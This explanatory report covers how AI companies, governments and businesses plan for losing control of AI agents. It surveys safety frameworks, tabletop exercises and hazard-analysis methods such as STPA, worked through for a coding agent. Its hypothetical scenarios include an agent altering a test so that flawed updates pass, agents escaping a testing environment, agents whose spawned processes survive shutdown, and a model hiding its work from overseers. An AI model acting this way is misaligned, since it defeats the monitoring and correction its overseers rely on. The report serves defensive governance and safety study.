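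The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in the Frontier Risk newsletter, reports that this version merges misalignment with machine-learning research and development. Connecting them makes sense because a model that can speed up AI research will probably work inside an AI company, where sabotage could affect later models. But a model with little research ability could still do harm if a power company gave it enough access. If the merged category depends on research ability alone, it could miss that case, which Anthropic's threshold could in principle cover. The commentary describes the update as an improvement overall, but says that the new section on governance is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

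The frameworks that several other companies published in 2025 had less to say about loss of control:

- Meta covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and left loss of control out. It also declined to sign the EU code that year.
- Microsoft tracked "advanced autonomy", and Amazon tracked automated AI research. Either could contribute to a loss of control, but both are descriptions of ability and not of people losing the power to stop a system.
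- xAI named loss of control as one of its two main types of risk, but its numerical limit came from one benchmark, called MASK, which tests whether a model will lie under pressure. The model had to be dishonest less than half the time.
- Cohere, which sells models to businesses, argued for a different focus. It put the emphasis on risks that companies can already observe and measure in the settings where their customers use AI.

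Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so an omission in 2025 may not reflect what a company does now. xAI's limit was weak even for its time. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed, and testing honesty under questioning does little to help a risk team judge whether the model can copy itself or whether staff could undo its work.

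Cohere's focus on observed harms is more reasonable than it might sound to people who worry about extinction, because a business that uses a model to search its contracts has more to fear from leaked data than from a model that seeks power. But this focus works badly for a failure that people may be unable to recover from, and business customers are now giving agents much more access than a contract search requires.

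### How a scenario reaches the board

NAVER, a South Korean internet company that trains its own models, published a safety framework in 2024 that names loss of control as a main concern and describes how risks reach the board. Staff from different teams first discuss possible risks in a group called the Future AI Center. A risk management working group then decides which issues to raise with the board. The board, or its risk management committee, makes the final decision.

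This is one of the few public descriptions of a workshop-like discussion with a defined path to the board. The weak point in that path is that the working group chooses what the board hears, so it may not pass on a scenario it finds far-fetched. Loss-of-control scenarios are especially likely to seem far-fetched to people who manage ordinary risks. It is also unclear from the description whether the board has ever considered such a scenario.

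A second channel for raising neglected scenarios would help. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its safety policy anonymously, to a choice of recipients, and the board gets a summary of these reports every quarter. If a report concerns the officer in charge of the policy, at least one of the available recipients must be a board member. The channel is for breaches of the policy, not neglected scenarios, but a company could easily extend the idea to a threat model that someone thinks the working group was wrong to drop.

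### Scoring the frameworks

In late 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the written frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from established practice in safety-critical industries. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in use among the 12, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research. Nearly all of them lacked a systematic way to search for risks they had not already thought of. Most frameworks start from a fixed list of risks, which is convenient for testing but leaves little chance of finding a failure that isn't on it. An open-ended workshop could help, provided that participants aren't given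 the list at the start.

Like the disclosure counts above, SaferAI's scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The scores also depend on which criteria are chosen and how they are weighted, so 35% does not mean that a company has dealt with 35% of the danger. They do show what a company has publicly committed to do, which matters more now that California can hold large developers to those commitments. The scores predate the 2026 frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so they are out of date for the companies with the most to report.

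### What ordinary companies face

Nearly all of this doesn't apply to a hospital or retailer that uses AI. Such an organisation is more likely to use two general standards, both published in 2023, which OpenAI also names as influences on its own framework. ISO 42001 describes how an organisation should manage AI, and independent auditors can certify that a company follows it. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

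Neither standard has a category called loss of control or calls for companies to consider a model that resists shutdown. ISO 42001 requires an organisation to assess AI risks and the effects of its systems on people and society, but lets it decide which risks to include. An annex lists "level of automation" as a possible source of risk. A company could therefore be certified without discussing what would happen if its staff couldn't stop an AI agent.

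NIST's framework addresses the practical problem more directly. It calls for companies to have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose behaviour is inconsistent with their intended use. This applies whether the cause is misalignment, a software fault or a bad instruction. For the retailer whose purchasing agent places orders all night, it raises useful questions about who can turn the agent off at three in the morning, how long that takes, and whether the suppliers will accept cancellations.

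## What happens when companies rehearse an AI catastrophe?

Executives at some frontier developers are already planning for a disaster, though much of the planning concerns how the public and politicians would react. In October, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through such scenarios. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut people off from banking, the internet or even power and water.

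In Curi's account, the cause could be a swarm of AI agents that escapes from a company's internal testing environment, or a criminal who finds an unexpected use for an available model. Only the first is clearly a loss of control, but the difference may not matter much for this kind of planning, because either would turn an already wary public further against the companies. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain strength in the November midterms and move fast to shut AI down. They also thought a shutdown would be difficult, partly because so much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, and partly because anyone can already download capable models.

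The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives saw no chance of regulation passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe. Starting early seems reasonable, since Congress might otherwise write those laws in a panic. But educating Congress also serves the companies' interests and does nothing to help an engineer stop a runaway agent.

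OpenAI confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson told Curi that teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Curi doesn't name the executives or give the date, script or result of any exercise. OpenAI says it holds exercises, but we can't tell whether any of them involve people losing control of a model.

### Earlier promises

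OpenAI once made a more specific promise in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which put an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of calling for safety drills and recommended at least one a year. The company wanted staff to build "muscle memory" by practising their default responses to fast-moving emergencies. It also wanted to test those responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture", an unusually frank aim. For example, staff who know exactly how to withdraw a model may still hesitate to do it the day before a launch.

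In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would "deprioritize safety drills" and instead continuously red-team its safeguards, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. The two methods test different things. A red team might discover that a monitor misses certain kinds of sabotage, but it probably wouldn't discover that the engineer who receives the monitor's warning at night doesn't know whom to wake. The incident plan that OpenAI described in 2026 lets staff hold a review after a real incident "if needed", which is too late to help with that incident. It is unclear whether the exercises OpenAI mentioned to Curi are revived drills or ones that never stopped.

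Anthropic undertook in 2023 to "document and test" its procedures for pausing training, restricting staff access to models and dealing with vulnerabilities in released models. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised exercises and listed three incidents to prepare for:

- a pause in training because a model has reached a dangerous level of capability
- a security incident involving model weights
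- a severe vulnerability in a released model, or a severe jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training).

None of these involves a model resisting its overseers or working too fast for them, so Anthropic could have kept this promise in full without rehearsing a loss of control.

The promise no longer appears among the policy's governance commitments. Anthropic describes the February 2026 version as a comprehensive rewrite but doesn't mention the removal in the change log. The company may well still hold exercises. It also now commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments, but that review can't cover the removed promise.

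Neither company appears to have published the results of a drill or exercise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) as part of a comparison of AI companies. It credits at least one developer with a full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months. The same developer had a written plan with a trigger for action, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. A live drill demands more than a tabletop exercise because staff have to carry out the response, for example by cutting off an agent's access. Without results, an outsider can't tell whether the drill went well.

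### How a tabletop exercise runs

The organisers first choose an objective, and a narrow one works best. "Find out whether we can stop the coding agent and undo its work within four hours" gives participants something to succeed or fail at, unlike a broad objective such as "Explore the risks of AI agents".

Then they assign roles. In a company's own rehearsal, people should usually play themselves, because the point is to find out who really has authority. In an exercise about public policy, participants may play somebody more senior or somebody on the other side. This can help them understand that person's problems, but it can't test their own chain of command.

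The Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) is a guide to running such a session in an hour. It recommends three to five participants, who can be staff, executives, board members or a mixture. They read general guidance beforehand but don't see the scenario until the day. After a first discussion, the facilitator introduces "injects", new information that raises the pressure. The table below applies the guide's timetable to the coding agent from the first section, with invented events.

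| Minutes | Stage | What the participants face |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Briefing | The monitor has flagged a change that the agent made three days ago. |
| 10–20 | First discussion | Should they stop the agent now, and who may order it? |
| 20–30 | First inject | The agent also changed a test, so two later updates passed when they should have failed. |
| 30–40 | Second inject | The head of infrastructure is on a flight, and a large customer asks whether its data is safe. |
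| 40–50 | Third inject | Going back to the last trusted version would erase three weeks of work by 60 engineers. |
| 50–60 | Review | Which problems did they find, who will fix each one, and by when? |

An hour-long exercise can force people to choose before they have the facts, though it can't reproduce the strain of a night without sleep. The facilitator's main task is to refuse vague answers. When someone offers to check the policy, the guide's suggested reply is to ask which policy, who owns it and where to find it. The facilitator also opens by promising that nobody will be blamed, which makes it easier for people to admit that they don't know. At the end, the group agrees on up to three priority problems and one to three actions it could realistically take in the next few months.

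The centre advises facilitators to steer the discussion away from how the AI works and back to governance. That is sensible when a chatbot has misled a customer about refunds, but it would be a mistake in a loss-of-control exercise. If the participants decide to "shut the agent down", somebody in the room has to know whether they can, because the agent may have started other processes that would keep running after it stopped. Without an engineer present, the group may not realise that its decision wouldn't have worked.

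### Exercises for governments

The most detailed public findings come from exercises for government officials. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research organisation RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a Cabinet.

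The crisis began when criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded and publicly backed FlowGPT's developer. If ministers acted against the company, they would have to admit a failure and damage an asset they considered strategic, but they at least had some influence over it.

In the second turn, the organisers removed that influence by having a competitor release an equally capable model with few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone could download it. Ministers who had planned to put pressure on one friendly company now needed another plan. This is a much better use of a second turn than adding more bad news, because it tests the assumption behind the first answer.

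The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem, because nobody had agreed beforehand how to tell the two apart. They couldn't assess the model's risks themselves, so they depended on whatever the developer chose to share. They also lacked basic information about how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Attempts to negotiate with other countries moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

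This suggests that an AI company's own exercise ought to include a call from officials. In a real emergency, officials with no independent evidence would ask the developer for some, quite possibly while its engineers were still trying to work out what had happened.

FlowGPT did what the criminals wanted, so that scenario is about misuse, not loss of control. A simulation in Washington in April 2025 came closer. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the think tank's staff gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at a frontier AI lab. Later developments included signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and hints that China might have discovered artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The participants played bodies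 such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, and had to decide how far to trust the intelligence, how to contain the incident and what response would be proportionate.

The ambiguity is the best part of this design. In the first hours of a real incident, people may not know whether they have lost control of anything, and a tidier script would have removed that uncertainty. But the institute describes the roles as those of the national security world, so the session tested how officials might react to a lab's crisis and showed little about how the lab would handle it. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. The session also included so many complications that it is hard to know which of them a better plan should have covered.

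The Institute for Security and Technology ran another loss-of-control exercise in June 2025. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, written after AI agents got into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, says the two exercises showed that monitoring and response "lag well behind" what models can do. A tabletop exercise can't establish that much. It can reveal that people share information slowly or don't know who is in charge, but measuring how often a monitor catches a misbehaving model requires running the monitor on a model.

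### Games that AI researchers have played

Some employees of frontier developers have taken part in exercises outside their companies. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has run its game more than 30 times. Participants have included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. The game begins in a fictional April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI system that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy.

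*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a first-person account of a game based on the same forecast. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. One played the US president, another the chief of staff, and a third the whole AI safety ecosystem, while the writer played a rogue AI. In Intelligence Rising, another tabletop game about AI, players act out a race between states and developers, such as the US, China, Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu.

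A researcher might learn a lot from such a game about how competition narrows everyone's choices. But having company employees take part doesn't make it a company rehearsal, because someone playing the president doesn't learn who at their own employer can suspend a training run.

The AI Futures Project reports that the game has helped its own thinking about how artificial general intelligence might develop. Using the game this way needs care, because the organisers build part of their forecast into the opening situation. If a player is assigned to play a rogue AI, for example, the presence of a rogue AI in the game is not evidence that real systems will go rogue.

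### What ordinary businesses rehearse

The Australian guide's three scenarios resemble things that already happen. A customer-service chatbot gives people misleading information, a recruitment tool raises concerns about discrimination, and a grant application drafted with generative AI contains inaccurate citations and claims. Each case involves real harm, but the organisation can presumably stop using the tool at any time. A retailer worried about its purchasing agent would need to write its own scenario, though it could keep the guide's timetable and facilitator questions.

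The US government's exercises in this area were about cybersecurity. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that more than 50 experts from governments and companies spent four hours on a simulated incident at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, in June 2024. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran the session through its partnership with industry and listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Cisco and others as participants. OpenAI's participation is a rare publicly documented case of a frontier developer taking part in a rehearsal.

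CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, which is standard practice, but an official told Axios that it explored "threats we are seeing now". The agency has since posted scenario materials on a page titled *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, which describes the subject as cyber incidents involving an AI-enabled system. The aims included examining how companies respond when such an incident unfolds in several stages and finding out what information companies and governments could usefully share.

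Lessons from the first exercise went into a playbook for handling AI security incidents, and participants in the second tested a draft of it. CISA credits about 150 specialists across the two sessions with shaping the playbook. None of the other exercises described here so visibly connects what people learned in one session to what they tested in the next. CISA also shared the lessons without revealing each company's weak points, which suggests that the need for secrecy is a weak excuse for publishing nothing.

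Company directors may need to rehearse an AI incident differently from their security teams. Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, written for a US association of corporate directors, warns boards against assuming that an AI incident will look like a cyberattack. Brown expects people to ask why the board allowed the system to act as it did, whereas after a cyberattack they ask how quickly the company responded. To answer, directors need records of the earlier decisions that gave the system its access, not just a good incident plan. A board exercise should therefore test whether anyone can find those records, as well as who gets told and when.

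The executives in Curi's report mostly expect a cyberattack. They would face Brown's question too if the attacker were a swarm of their own AI agents.

### Do exercises improve the response?

There is little direct evidence that rehearsing an AI catastrophe helps people respond better to a real one. The published findings from RAND, CISA and the Institute for Security and Technology cover what participants found difficult or wrote down, but not how the same people later performed in a real emergency.

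Emergency management has a much longer history of exercises, but the evidence that they work is fairly weak. Researchers often rely on participants' own reports that they feel better prepared, because disasters are rare and can't be studied in randomised experiments. In the best-known case, in July 2004, US officials rehearsed the response to a fictional hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, and the rescue effort was badly disorganised. The officials had chosen almost exactly the right scenario, but they had not finished turning the lessons into working plans. This doesn't prove that the exercise was useless, because nobody knows how the response would have gone without it, but it does make the last ten minutes of the Australian timetable look like the most important ones.

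The most consistent finding about AI emergencies is that people don't know when to declare one. An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write escalation procedures and test them in regular exercises. The officials in the European exercises also lacked a clear threshold, and Brown urges boards to set one. The findings are not fully independent, because van Soest and another researcher, Sana Zakaria, worked on both RAND reports.

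The overlap makes it unclear what the exercises added, since Somani and colleagues had already identified the missing threshold a year earlier. Perhaps the main benefit is persuasion. An official who has spent half an hour arguing about whether a situation is a crisis is more likely to want a threshold than one who has only read that it would be useful. That seems plausible, but it would be worth checking whether any of the three governments has since adopted a threshold.

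A fairly inexpensive drill could give a company better evidence than participants' agreement that the session was valuable. The company could tell staff, without warning, to cut off a coding agent's access and restore an earlier version of a test system, and time how long they take. If they need six hours the first time and one hour after some changes, they have improved at something that matters. The drill would test only one kind of failure, and a misaligned agent that was hiding its work would be harder to deal with.

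### How a script can mislead

Spending an afternoon on a vivid fictional scenario may make participants think the event is more likely, even though the exercise provides no evidence of how probable it is.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the problem in 1983. They asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in a given year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave a higher probability. This can't be right, because a flood caused by a California earthquake is also a flood in North America. The earthquake makes the story easier to imagine, but each added detail is one more thing that has to happen.

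A tabletop script is full of such details. Suppose a story depends on five things going wrong in turn, each with an even chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then 1 in 32, or about 3%, and a sixth step would lower it further. Yet the participants have just spent an hour in which all five went wrong. The organiser can't leave the details out, because participants need something specific to respond to.

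Participants sometimes have good reason to leave more worried than they came. If they discover that nobody can cut off the agent's access at night, an incident is more likely to cause serious harm than they had thought. One way to distinguish worry based on such discoveries from the effect of a gripping story is to ask each person privately, before and after the session, to estimate the chance that the opening event happens within a year and the chance of serious harm if it does. The discussion could easily justify a change in the second estimate. If the first also rises sharply, and nobody has learned anything new about what might cause the event, the story is the most likely explanation.

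The same caution applies to the forecasts in Curi's report. Many people in the industry told her that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. They may have good evidence from their work, but people who already expect a disaster are more likely to plan for one, so their companies' rehearsals should not make anyone else more confident in the date.

Scripts also favor failures that start with a clear event, because an exercise needs one to open with. This bias matters especially for loss of control, since some of the failures that worry researchers have no such event. In the coding-agent story, the company doesn't lose control on any particular day. Once the facilitator announces that the monitor has flagged a change, participants can skip noticing the problem, which may be the hardest part. A fairer test would start with an ordinary week's logs and review times, with the problem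 somewhere in them and no announcement.

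## How can a workshop turn a vague scenario into specific hazards?

A workshop that starts with "the AI gets out of control" needs a way to get from there to a problem an engineer can fix. Most AI companies seem to rely on conversation. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of finding hazards. People may have excellent ideas in a free discussion, but afterwards nobody can tell whether they covered everything important or just ran out of time.

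Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have worked for decades on turning vague scenarios into specific hazards. After rejecting several better-known tools, Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods from these fields to the generic AI company in the coding-agent story.

### Why the usual tools fit badly

A common approach is to split a threat into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. Cybersecurity teams can do this because they have a public catalogue of the steps attackers take, MITRE ATT&CK, and decades of records to help estimate the probabilities, but there is no such catalogue or long record for loss of control.

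Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, are more hopeful. They designed a six-step method for loss of control as well as for cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation. A team writes a scenario, breaks it into quantities and estimates the risk without AI. It then picks indicators such as benchmark scores, uses them to estimate how much risk AI adds, and combines the results into an estimate of the chance of a given amount of damage in a year. Murray and colleagues have tested the method extensively on cyberattacks, where it makes sense to ask how large the risk would be without AI. That baseline is much less clear for losing control of an AI system.

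Experts can't easily supply the missing numbers. Bengio and colleagues report that opinions on the likelihood of loss of control vary greatly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 specialists, reports no consensus even on the state of the art in modelling AI risk. This is awkward for companies that signed the EU code, because they committed to using state-of-the-art methods and the code doesn't define the term.

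Simulated failures are another possible source of numbers. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses 400 test cases in contained environments, because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. It compares the failure rates of 13 models with a score intended to predict loss of control. This is a sensible check on whether the score measures anything, but a failure rate in cases that researchers designed is not the chance that a company will lose control of its coding agent next year.

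Other tools use diagrams or tables and can work without numbers. Engineers draw a fault tree by starting with an unwanted outcome and working backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For an event tree, they start with a trigger and work forwards, adding two branches at each safeguard, one where it works and one where it fails. US nuclear regulators used both in a 1975 study of reactor accidents. A failure-mode table lists each part of a system, how it could fail and what would follow.

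Carlucci and colleagues object that these tools direct attention to broken parts or a clear trigger. Nothing breaks in the coding-agent story. An engineer could add a box labelled "too much code for the reviewers" to a fault tree, but only after somebody had thought of that problem, and drawing the tree would not have helped them much to think of it.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that older tools, including fault trees, event trees and failure-mode tables, can still be adapted to advanced AI. They also favour the bow tie, a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Measures meant to prevent the event go between it and its causes, and measures meant to limit the damage go between it and its consequences.

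Carlucci and colleagues also rejected bow ties, citing *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) in support. That review warns that bow ties ignore interactions between causes, but it recommends that companies start with them because they are simple, and reserve the method Carlucci and colleagues prefer for complex problems. A bow tie seems reasonable for an afternoon workshop on a sudden event, such as a model copying itself, but it is a poor way to study a gradual problem, such as a company falling behind its own agent.

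### Working through one hazard

The preferred method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work. Its premise is that accidents happen when the people and machines controlling a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as intended.

The analysis begins with **losses**, which are outcomes that the people responsible for the system refuse to accept. Carlucci and colleagues list six for their generic developer. The two most relevant are losing proprietary information and losing human control over the company's infrastructure or code. The others concern the company's ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue and legal position.

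The list omits harm to the public. Carlucci and colleagues include only the company's losses because they think mixing them with society's would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements. In a workshop, that choice could lead staff to judge a public disaster mainly by its cost to shareholders. Adding "death or serious injury outside the company" to the list would easily correct this.

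The next step is to identify **hazards**, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Carlucci and colleagues list eight, including an agent that acts faster than its overseers can respond and a system that staff can't safely roll back. Those two fit the coding-agent story quite well. The example here uses another, in which the company's safeguards are too weak for what the deployed model can do or for how independently it works.

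Suppose a company's coding agent normally spends 20 minutes at a time on small repairs. The company then installs a new model that can work alone for four hours on large changes, but nobody updates the monitoring, the permissions or the procedure for stopping the agent. The company is now in a hazardous state, even though no harm has occurred yet.

The analysts then turn the hazard around to get **constraints**, which are conditions the company must maintain. For this hazard, Carlucci and colleagues write three:

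- Safeguards must always be at least strong enough for the model's actual abilities and independence.
- If they are not, the company must detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work that they can cover.
- If a loss has already occurred, the company must stop the model, check everything it did while the safeguards were too weak, repair the harm, and keep the model off until tests show that the new safeguards are adequate.

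These are still too general to test because they don't define "strong enough". But they also include repair, which a group that thinks only about keeping the agent under control might forget to plan.

To find out who could enforce the constraints, the analysts draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. Carlucci and colleagues put a safety and security team at the top, then a software engineer, then the coding agent, with the company's code at the bottom. The diagram shows the agent as something people control, but also as a controller, because it changes the code.

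Each controller acts on its understanding of what lies below it, and that understanding may be out of date. In the example, the safety team still assumes that the agent works for 20 minutes.

The diagram also shows that nobody in the paper's own example has an action for strengthening the safeguards, although one of the constraints requires this. Carlucci and colleagues analyse seven control actions. The safety team can stop the agent or replace its output with a trusted model's response. The engineer can stop the agent, instruct it or change its permissions. The agent can write code and run commands. Changing permissions comes closest to strengthening the safeguards. Workshop participants who noticed the gap would need to add the action and decide who may take it.

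The analysts now look for **unsafe control actions** by asking the same four questions about every order in the diagram. The table shows the answers for the safety team's order to stop the agent.

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the order? | The agent keeps running while it produces harmful output. |
| What if somebody gives it unnecessarily? | The team stops an agent that is working normally. |
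| What if the timing is wrong? | The team stops the agent after it has already produced harmful output. |
| What if the action lasts too long or ends too soon? | None listed. |

Carlucci and colleagues concentrate on cases where the order to stop an agent comes too late. The company is in the hazardous state for as long as the agent runs without adequate safeguards, so a late stop prolongs that state even though it doesn't weaken the safeguards.

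The last step is to write **loss scenarios**, which explain why the unsafe action might happen. The safety team might have good information but decide badly or slowly. The information might be wrong or late. The order might never reach the agent, or the agent might not respond to it as expected. To explain a late stop, Carlucci and colleagues highlight a slow approval procedure and a warning that takes too long to reach the person who needs it.

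Suppose the new model in the example makes a harmful change at 9.10, ten minutes into a session that ends at 13.00. The monitor examines the session only after it ends, and a person sees the warning at 13.30. (Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of its monitoring, which gives a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an interaction and human review.) The person on duty then needs two managers to approve a shutdown, which takes until 15.00, nearly six hours after the change.

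The same procedure would have taken just over two hours with the old model's 20-minute sessions, so the safeguards have become much weaker even though nobody changed them. The company could save an hour and a half by removing the managers' approval, but it would still take more than four hours to react, mostly because nobody looks at the work until the session ends.

The workshop could therefore finish with a requirement like this: "By 1 March, the head of safety oversight must ensure that the monitor scores the agent's work at least every 15 minutes, and that the engineer on duty can stop the agent within 10 minutes of a high-risk score without asking a manager. Nobody may install a new model until a drill with that model has met both limits."

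This requirement has an owner, a deadline and two measurable targets. If the monitor recognises the harmful change, the engineer can stop the agent within 25 minutes. People who can stop an agent quickly will sometimes stop one that is working normally. That hazard is another entry in the table, and the company has to decide how many false alarms it will tolerate.

A retailer can use the same steps for its purchasing agent. The loss might be money spent on stock that nobody wants, and the hazard might be that the agent can commit more money overnight than staff can recover in the morning. The requirement could be a nightly spending limit, owned by the head of purchasing. The retailer can see why the limit would help without settling whether the agent is misaligned.

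### Who is responsible for each control?

STPA works best when people already know who can do what. To check whether they do, Carlucci and colleagues used a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). Engineers normally apply STECA before a system is built, using an early description of how it should operate. They look for orders without an owner, decisions without feedback, and controllers whose responsibilities conflict.

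AI developers don't publish such a description of their internal safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues wrote one by combining several companies' safety frameworks, reports on models and risks, and legal requirements. They then listed everything the arrangement would need in order to work and marked what the sources didn't specify.

This produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The sources describe monitoring, access controls and code review in some detail, so the problems there mostly concern whether the safeguards are sufficient, such as whether a half-hour delay is short enough for a fast agent. There is much less information about who makes decisions. Four control actions have no named person or team to carry them out:

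- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and preparing the quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting the model, or moving its work to a weaker, trusted model or to people
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California's law requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, so large developers have presumably assigned at least those jobs. Carlucci and colleagues note that the owners may exist without appearing in public documents. An employee with access to internal procedures could probably find out whether they exist in an afternoon.

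They also found that the sources name someone who may expand a deployment but no one who may scale it back. For example, a senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. If this gap exists in practice, it is worrying, because a company may need to withdraw a model much faster than it approved it.

Elsewhere in the same analysis, however, the safety officer's decisions about scaling include restricting the scope of deployment. The clearest gap is therefore narrower: the sources don't name anyone responsible for pulling back a model already in use when confidence in it falls. A company can fill this gap by naming someone in one sentence of its incident plan, provided that person can overrule the managers who want to keep the model running.

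It is also unclear who is responsible for the safeguards. The sources describe restrictions on which commands an agent may run, for example, but not who updates them as the agent changes. In the worked example, the person making these updates should have noticed on Monday that the procedures no longer suited the model.

### How safeguards weaken in ordinary work

A company could assign every responsibility and still lose control gradually. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to study how this might happen. Analysts list the activities that make up a job, work out how each depends on the others, and ask what happens when several of them vary slightly at once, even though each variation may be acceptable by itself.

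Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities: directing the agent, writing the code, adding it to the company's software, monitoring the agent, supplying the infrastructure, and setting the rules. They derived four ways good safeguards could deteriorate.

The most gradual hazard is a drift in the rules. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and never withdraw them, remove monitoring rules that have not caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the amount of code grows. Each decision is easy to defend, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, so several safeguards weaken together. A company that counts on a second safeguard to catch what the first misses may be overestimating its protection.

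A new model can cause a similar mismatch overnight, as in the worked example. Carlucci and colleagues note that this could happen if staff get access to a model before testing is complete or before the company has adjusted its monitors.

In the other two patterns, the agent influences the checks on its own work. As it contributes more code, tests and documentation, people increasingly judge its later work against its earlier work, so a mistake it makes consistently could come to look normal. Reviewers also get the agent's explanation with its code. If they read the explanation first, they may check whether the code matches it instead of asking whether the change is a good idea. A company could test this at low cost by planting faults in the code, giving the explanation to only some reviewers, and comparing how many faults each group finds.

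Workshop participants could look for these patterns in company records rather than ask whether code review exists. They could check how many changes each reviewer handled this month and last, how long people took to act on alerts, and how many permission exceptions are more than 90 days old. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies publish such figures only in aggregate and give the details to an auditor in confidence, because the details could reveal weaknesses.

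FRAM analysts are supposed to watch people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public accounts of how the work should be done. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. That is reasonable for an overloaded review team, but it means FRAM is of little use for analyzing a model that deliberately works against its overseers.

Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STECA first to find missing responsibilities, then STPA to find dangerous decisions, and finally FRAM to see how the arrangement might decay. They ran the three methods in parallel, so they haven't tested this order.

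### How far can a company trust the results?

Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic company from public sources, and they haven't confirmed that any of the hazards occurs at a real developer. They don't rank the hazards because they have no data on how often things go wrong. A company could rank them using its own incident records and review times, and it would need to, since it can't fix everything at once.

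Different analysts would also produce different results from the same information, because they have to decide where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which losses matter. Carlucci and colleagues regard this as normal for such methods, which make judgements visible so that others can challenge them. They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, found these far too specific to be useful, and had another instance of the model group them into about 30 types. People checked the output, but the model may still have influenced which possibilities anyone considered.

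In an STPA study published in December 2025, Barrett and colleagues examined a single control loop, in which people oversee a system that contains an AI, and only while the system is operating. They left out managers, regulators and interactions between agents. They compiled a table of general causes rather than analysing one company in depth. These causes include a controller who underestimates the AI's abilities or depends on it too much to turn it off. Staff at any organisation can use the table as prompts when they write loss scenarios.

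Barrett and colleagues tried their prompts on an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in chat messages. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is a threat that nobody identifies. One of their unsafe control actions is staff taking an inadequate agent out of operation too late, which is almost the same failure that Carlucci and colleagues highlighted.

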